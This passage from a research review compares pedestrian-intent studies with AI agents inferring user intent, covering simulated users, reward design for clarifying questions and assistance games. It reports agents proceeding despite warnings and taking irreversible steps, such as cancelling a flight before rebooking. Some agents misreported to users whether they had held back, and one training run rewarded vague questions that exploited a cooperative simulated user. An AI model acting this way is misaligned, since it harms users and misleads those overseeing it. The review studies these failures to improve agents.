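A saved conversation has the same limitation as recorded traffic, because it doesn't show how the user would have answered a different question. The tests by Ji and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues don't use saved conversations, but their agents never get a reply, so these tests can't show whether asking would have worked. The tests by Tang, Pu, Sikes and their co-authors are closed-loop, because a simulated user answers whatever the agent asks.

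Simulated users can be unrealistic, like the simulated pedestrian that was hit far too often. They tend to be too helpful. Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions with 19 people playing the operator. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, while an ordinary simulated operator left it out in 7%. People may assume that the agent already knows the fact, or say only that the plan won't work.

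This didn't make the simulated operator easier in every respect. On the same 22 tasks, the same agent's first plan failed in 48.5% of runs with the simulated operator and 32.9% with people. After revisions, the failure rates were 6.1% and 7.6%. Tang and colleagues then adjusted their simulated operator to match the recorded sessions, which makes it a better basis for a test, although 19 people is a small sample.

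*Lost in Simulation* (2026) also compared simulated users with real ones and found that the simulated ones asked more questions and were more polite. They were especially poor stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which summarises the comparison, reports that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the simulated user. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones.

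A simulated user may also be too easily satisfied. In an example from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), a user wants a logo and a banner for a video channel. The simulated user was about equally positive whether the agent delivered image files or only text prompts for making them, so a designer who scored agents by that user's satisfaction could not tell which one had made the images.

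### Undecided users, split judgements and changing answers

Overall scores can hide results on the hard cases, as they did with the most ambiguous simulated pedestrians. Two of the agent tests break results down by difficulty. Pu and colleagues report results separately for critical, divergent and benign gaps, and Ji and colleagues for each level of vagueness.

In all of these tests, the user has a definite goal that the request fails to state, like a pedestrian who wants to cross but whose intent the car can't read. An undecided user can't yet answer "Which files do you want to delete?" The agent might help more by showing what is in each file, or by leaving the job until tomorrow, than by asking. A test could include simulated users who make up their minds during the conversation, partly in response to what the agent shows them. It could measure how often the user's final choice changes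 when the agent lists the same options in a different order. A high rate would mean that the agent was influencing the preference it was supposed to infer.

Observers may also disagree about what the agent should have done. Ji and colleagues count one action as correct for each job, but acknowledge that an agent may sometimes choose a defensible alternative. When they checked their automatic labels for runs in which the agent hadn't acted, a person agreed with 85 of 100 labels and called 7 cases unclear. They excluded those 7 when calculating agreement, which is normal when checking a labelling program but removes the cases that resemble a hesitant pedestrian.

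Road researchers learned more by keeping each person's vote. An agent test could show 20 people the request and the files, have each say whether they would act, ask the user a question or hold back, and record the proportions. An agent that interrupts the user when all 20 would have gone ahead makes a clearer mistake than one that interrupts when they are evenly split. Tang and colleagues' solver makes these votes unnecessary only when a program can work out the best plan.

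Tests should also measure consistency. Huang and colleagues check whether an agent succeeds on every attempt at a task, much as Rasouli and Kotseruba required a model to be right on every sample of a pedestrian. When something was missing or ambiguous, DeepSeek's V4 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 39.9% of tasks, but all three times on only 11.0%. A user who saw one successful run would overestimate the chance that the next would succeed.

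This measures consistency between separate runs, but a pedestrian model has to stay consistent within one encounter. Liu and colleagues' test comes closer to measuring this in agents. In 97 of their pairs, the reason to stop appears only after the agent has started work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had received the warning in a tool's output and went ahead anyway. An agent can also lose track of an earlier instruction, as the Waymo apparently did with the officer's order when something blocked its view. To test for this, the user could write "leave the March files alone" at the start, and the agent could then do 50 steps of unrelated work before being given a reason to free up disk space.

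### Can people tell what the agent will do?

The studies of lights on cars tested people's understanding as well as the machine's. Agents need the same kind of test, because users can only correct a plan they understand.

Two studies show how an agent can mislead its user. In 17.8% of the runs that should have ended in a stop, Liu and colleagues' agents held back but didn't tell the user. In another 2.6%, the agent told the user it had held back, but in most of these cases it had already taken the action it should have avoided. In Wen and colleagues' study, reports on incomplete questions were about as well supported by their sources as reports on complete ones, so a reader could find the citations accurate and not notice that the report answered a different question.

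*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested whether models can make themselves understood through movement. Two simulated characters share a room with two boxes. The first knows which box holds a reward and has to guide the second to it or, in some trials, mislead the second. Over ten rounds, both can move, turn and change their facial expression, and in every third round they also speak.

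Most of the 11 vision-language models failed at the first step, because the character's movements and gaze didn't point consistently to either box. A few gave clear signals, but the other character's choice was almost unrelated to those signals. A system with a separate, hand-built component for tracking the other character's beliefs succeeded at both steps. This suggests a model can have the information it needs about another party and still fail to act on it. But the models were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and no people took part, so the results don't show how a leading model would do or whether a person would have followed the signals that the simulated partner ignored.

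A test with people could copy the false yielding light from the Leeds simulator. Participants would approve a series of short plans, and the agent would carry out each one exactly. On a later trial, the agent would depart from the plan, and the researchers would count how many people noticed in time to stop it. Asking participants to predict each step before the agent took it would also help separate those who understood the agent from those who merely trusted it.

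## What does the road research suggest about training agents to infer intent?

If tests show that an agent guesses when it should ask, its developer has to change the training. Experiments on language models show that a model can learn when to ask, and that practising with a realistic simulated user can make an assistant more useful to people. The road research adds a warning about copying recorded behaviour and an argument for keeping annotators' disagreements in the labels, though both lessons apply to agents only by analogy.

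### Copying what people did

In imitation learning, a developer collects records of people doing a task and trains a model to predict their next step. Models trained on the Toronto footage relied heavily on the car's speed, which reflected what the human driver had already worked out about the pedestrian.

Office records could mislead an agent in the same way. Suppose a human assistant gets the message "clear out the old project folder" and deletes everything within a minute, because she and her client had gone through the files by phone that morning. The log contains the message and the deletion but not the call. A model trained on many such logs could learn that a one-line message is enough reason to delete a folder. A developer could check for this with Azarmi and colleagues' swap, keeping the user's messages but replacing the assistant's earlier steps with those from another log, then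 measuring how much the model's prediction of the user's goal changes. Only a test like this would show whether real agents have the problem.

There is direct evidence of a different weakness, that a model may not ask clarifying questions even after training on examples of them. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on about 1,300 example conversations that included clarifying questions. Its answers improved, but it asked no questions in the test. The training was brief, so more of it might have helped.

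### Rewarding useful questions

Li and colleagues then trained the same model by reinforcement learning. The requests were about financial tables. In one, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", and the table gives a figure for 2018 and another for 2019. Training works like this:

1. The model makes five attempts at the same request. In each, it can ask up to three questions before it answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o plays the user and knows which year the user means.
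2. The final answer earns between 0 and 1, depending on how many words it shares with the correct answer.
3. Each question earns credit for how much the reply helped. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply and without it. The credit is 0.3 × (ln *P* with the reply − ln *P* without it), within fixed limits.
4. The attempt earns a bonus or penalty for the decision to ask, based on whether the dataset labels the request ambiguous.
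5. The model becomes more likely to repeat what scored above the average of the five attempts.

If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the question earns 0.3 × ln 4, or 0.42. A vague question whose reply only repeats the request earns about nothing. The bonuses are:

| | Asked | Did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Labelled clear | −0.3 | 0 |

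In the carryforward example, an untrained model asked "Could you provide more context?", got the request back in other words, and answered wrongly. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly. Across 1,952 test requests, the results were:

| | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answers at once | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Untrained, always asks | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
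| Untrained, chooses whether to ask | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Imitation only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for answers only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Full method without the bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Full method without credit for replies | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Full method | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The bonus mostly taught the model when to ask, and the credit for replies made its questions more useful. When the model under training scored its own questions, instead of the frozen copy scoring them, it asked about only 23% of the ambiguous requests.

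The trained model still asks too much. Only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of 1,000 requests it would ask for clarification on about 140 that needed it and 218 that didn't. The penalty for a wrong answer is also never more than about a point. The method therefore doesn't train a model to ask more often when a mistake would do more damage, which Ji and colleagues found agents were weak at. An agent that handles files would need training with bigger penalties for worse mistakes.

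A reward for information can also backfire. In early runs for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the agent learned to ask whether the user had anything to add, and the overly cooperative simulated user responded by revealing the next part of its hidden goal. The agent earned high rewards without learning to ask specific questions, so the researchers had to train it with a stricter simulated user.

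### When annotators disagree about what is unclear

Li and colleagues' bonus depends on a yes-or-no label for each request, so it has the same weakness as the rounded labels in PIE. Suppose a share *q* of annotators would call a request ambiguous, and training uses one randomly chosen annotator's vote each time. The average bonuses are then

asking: 0.3*q* − 0.3(1 − *q*)

not asking: −0.3*q*

Asking earns more than not asking when *q* is above one third. If 8 of 20 annotators call a request ambiguous, asking averages −0.06 and not asking averages −0.12. But if the developer rounds that vote to "clear", asking earns −0.3 and not asking earns 0. Rounding therefore trains the agent not to ask whenever between a third and a half of the annotators call a request ambiguous.

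This follows from arithmetic, and the road research adds little experimental support. Rasouli and colleagues rounded their votes, and Ashayer and colleagues softened every label by the same amount, so neither study shows how much a model gains from training on the real vote proportions.

Li and colleagues suggest replacing the labels with a measure of how much the model's sampled answers differ in meaning, but they haven't tested this. The pedestrian work is a reason for caution, because the uncertainty of Zhang and colleagues' model tracked human disagreement on one dataset but not on the other.

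Soft labels could also train an agent to say how sure it is about what a user wants. As with pedestrians, the developer would have to convert vote shares into real probabilities. This is easier with agents, because developers can ask users afterwards what they wanted and check the agent's confidence against their answers.

### Practising on simulated users

Reinforcement learning needs far more conversations than people could supply, so another language model usually plays the user. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) shows a common way to build this simulated user. A model rewrites a precise request as a vague one for the agent, and the simulated user relies on the precise version to answer the agent's questions.

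Simulated users are easier to deal with than people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline and shop customers in 165 tasks, and ran 31 simulated users through the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Asked for a name and postcode, one person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to return an air purifier. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences and finished in three turns.

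When GPT-4o simulated users, it also expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its turns, twice as often as people did. Zhou and colleagues then told a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, to behave more like a person, including by sounding unsure. Its rate rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people on the same tasks, and its overall likeness to people fell. An agent trained on simulated users like these could learn to interpret hesitation that real customers rarely show.

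In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users. They then had 283 people do writing tasks with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with a model role-playing a user did no better than the untrained one, winning 50.6% of the choices. The assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58.1%.

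In its own training environment, with the role-playing user, the role-play-trained assistant scored about as well as the other assistant, 88.5 out of 100 against 88.7. With the simulator trained on real messages, it scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. Gesnouin and colleagues saw the same thing when they moved pedestrian models to unfamiliar footage. But this lesson doesn't depend on the road research, because Suh and colleagues tested it on language models and with people. Their tests covered only writing tasks, and they rewarded general quality rather than good questions.

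It's less clear how to tell in advance which simulator will train the better agent. Suh and colleagues used the same method as an earlier simulator called UserLM. When Zhou and colleagues compared simulators, a version of UserLM scored only 62 out of 100 for likeness to people, while the best general model scored 76. They think it followed the detailed customer instructions poorly, which matters less when the task is to chat about a blog post. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that agents trained with its simulator, which also learned from human conversations, did better with nine simulated users that weren't part of their training. This is encouraging, but simulated users could all share the same faults.

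### Users who haven't decided

Zhou and colleagues told their human participants what to want, so even those people weren't undecided. Some newer simulators do change what they ask for. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), the user's request shifts from turn to turn but always ends at a target fixed in advance. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) finds that other simulators drift from their assigned goals by mistake, which could look like a change of mind.

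The simulated user in *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the undecided pedestrian. This user starts with a vague wish, such as a poem with an animal in it, and has more specific wishes they haven't discovered yet, such as for a pet, and then for a cat. The user can't mention a cat until the assistant has suggested one, shown one, or offered enough near misses. Asking "What type of pet?" doesn't help, because the user doesn't know yet. The assistant earns a point for each wish it helps the user discover and loses up to a point for a long reply.

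Kim and colleagues first told two models, without training them, to help users discover what they wanted. Meta's Llama mostly asked clarifying questions, and the share of wishes it uncovered in a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Qwen offered concrete options, and its share in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. Training then raised Qwen's share to 45.2%. These results are partly due to the simulator's rules, which make open questions fail.

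A trial with 75 people is a fairer test. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 72% for the model with instructions. With about 25 people in each group, the gap between 84% and 80% is one person. People who used the trained model also tended to finish sooner.

Kim and colleagues assume that users already have wishes for the assistant to uncover. But a pedestrian who hasn't decided whether to cross may have no intent to uncover, and may cross only because the car slowed down. The assumption also makes training safer than real use, because the assistant can't earn points by talking the simulated user into something outside its list of wishes. An agent rewarded whenever a real user settles on something could learn to pressure users into deciding. Kim and colleagues found that only 4 of the 75 people clearly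 reversed a preference, but those people were writing stories and poems. Someone deciding whether to delete a year of work may waver more.

### The assistance game

All these methods add a reward for asking or for discovering wishes. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a setting in which good questions need no reward of their own. In an *assistance game*, as researchers now call it, a machine is rewarded for achieving a person's goal without being told what the goal is. The game has these parts:

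- the possible states of the world, *S*
- the actions open to the person and to the machine at each step
- a rule *T* for how likely each next state is, given the current state and both actions
- the goal *θ*, which the person knows and the machine does not
- a reward *R*, which depends on the state, both actions and *θ*, and which both players receive
- the starting probabilities *P*₀ of each state and goal, which both players know
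- a discount *γ*, which makes later rewards count for less

In the folder example, *θ* is the set of files the user wants gone. Deleting a file she wants to keep lowers the agent's reward as much as hers, so the agent gains from asking whenever the answer is worth more than the interruption, and she gains from explaining what she wants. The agent also doesn't adopt her wishes as its own. For example, a robot that watches someone's morning routine should learn to bring that person coffee rather than to want coffee itself.

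The game also shows why recorded behaviour can mislead an agent that learns from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers that she prefers paperclips and makes 90 more, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that she has little preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better overall by making the choice that looks undecided. Logs are more like the first case, because they record people doing their own work rather than trying to teach an agent.

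One serious objection is the amount of computation required. The 2016 method has to consider what the person would do under every possible goal. With ten files there are 1,024 possible goals, so even if she can only answer yes or no, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to match answers to goals. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed that exponential factor and the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. But Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied a version in which the two players meet repeatedly. They developed efficient algorithms that approach about 63% of the best possible joint result, and proved that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

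The game also relies on unrealistic assumptions about people. The two players can follow the best joint strategy only if they coordinate beforehand and start from the same probabilities, but few users know what probabilities an agent assigns to their goals. The person's goal is fixed from the start, so the game doesn't cover people who are still making up their minds. Like the car that brakes to see whether someone steps out, the machine learns the wrong thing if it misjudges how a person with each goal would behave.

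The game's assumption of a shared reward is more natural for agents than for cars, because an agent works for its user. A robotaxi's passengers and the woman at the crosswalk both want to get where they are going, and one side has to wait.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* applies the game to language models. One model proposes several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's reply to a question under each interpretation to estimate how much asking would help. In simulated household tasks with hidden preferences, such as serving drinks first, the method satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When users could correct an answer afterwards, the method relied on those corrections and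 asked less, while the alternatives asked more. The method looks only one question ahead and hasn't been tested with real users.

### Letting the user see what comes next

An agent can also make its own intentions easier to read. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention 2013 work by Dragan and Srinivasa on *legible motion*, the movement that best communicates a robot's intention. A robot arm reaching for one of two cups close together would normally take the shortest path, which looks much the same for either cup until the end. A legible path swings out to one side early, so an observer can tell which cup the arm is reaching for.

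To score a movement, they take the probability that an observer would give to the true goal at each moment, and average it with more weight on the early moments. Take a car that is going to yield, with weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the first three seconds. The probabilities are invented:

| | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes late | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
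| Brakes early | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

Both cars stop, but the pedestrian can tell sooner that the one braking early will stop. The simulator studies support this, since people started crossing earlier in front of cars that braked early.

The counterpart for a software agent is the order of its steps. An agent that lists the March files, moves them to a bin and then empties it gives the user two chances to object. Liu and colleagues saw agents do the reverse. One agent, asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and then told the user, who was left with no flight. It is sensible to put the steps that reveal a plan before those that can't be undone, but the idea that this will help users understand the agent sooner rests on an analogy with moving robots and cars.

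Many agents announce a plan in words and then carry it out. The announcement only helps if the user reads it, and the approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts doesn't show how many users do. Showing more detail can also have drawbacks. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study could see the agent's intermediate steps, and some complained that its replies were too long.

The folder example shows how much reading would be needed. The agent is 80% sure that the user wants a file deleted, and a wrong deletion costs 100. Suppose it announces the deletion and goes ahead unless she objects, and she notices a mistake with probability *r*. The expected cost is

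0.2 × 100 × (1 − *r*) = 20(1 − *r*)

Leaving the file alone has a penalty of 4, so the announcement is better only if she would catch more than 80% of mistakes. A direct question has a penalty of 1, so the announcement is better than asking only if she would catch more than 95%.

Many people in the Leeds simulator trusted a light that falsely signalled the car would yield, even though they were watching for a car that could hit them. Someone approving an agent's tenth plan of the day may well check it less carefully than those people watched the car.
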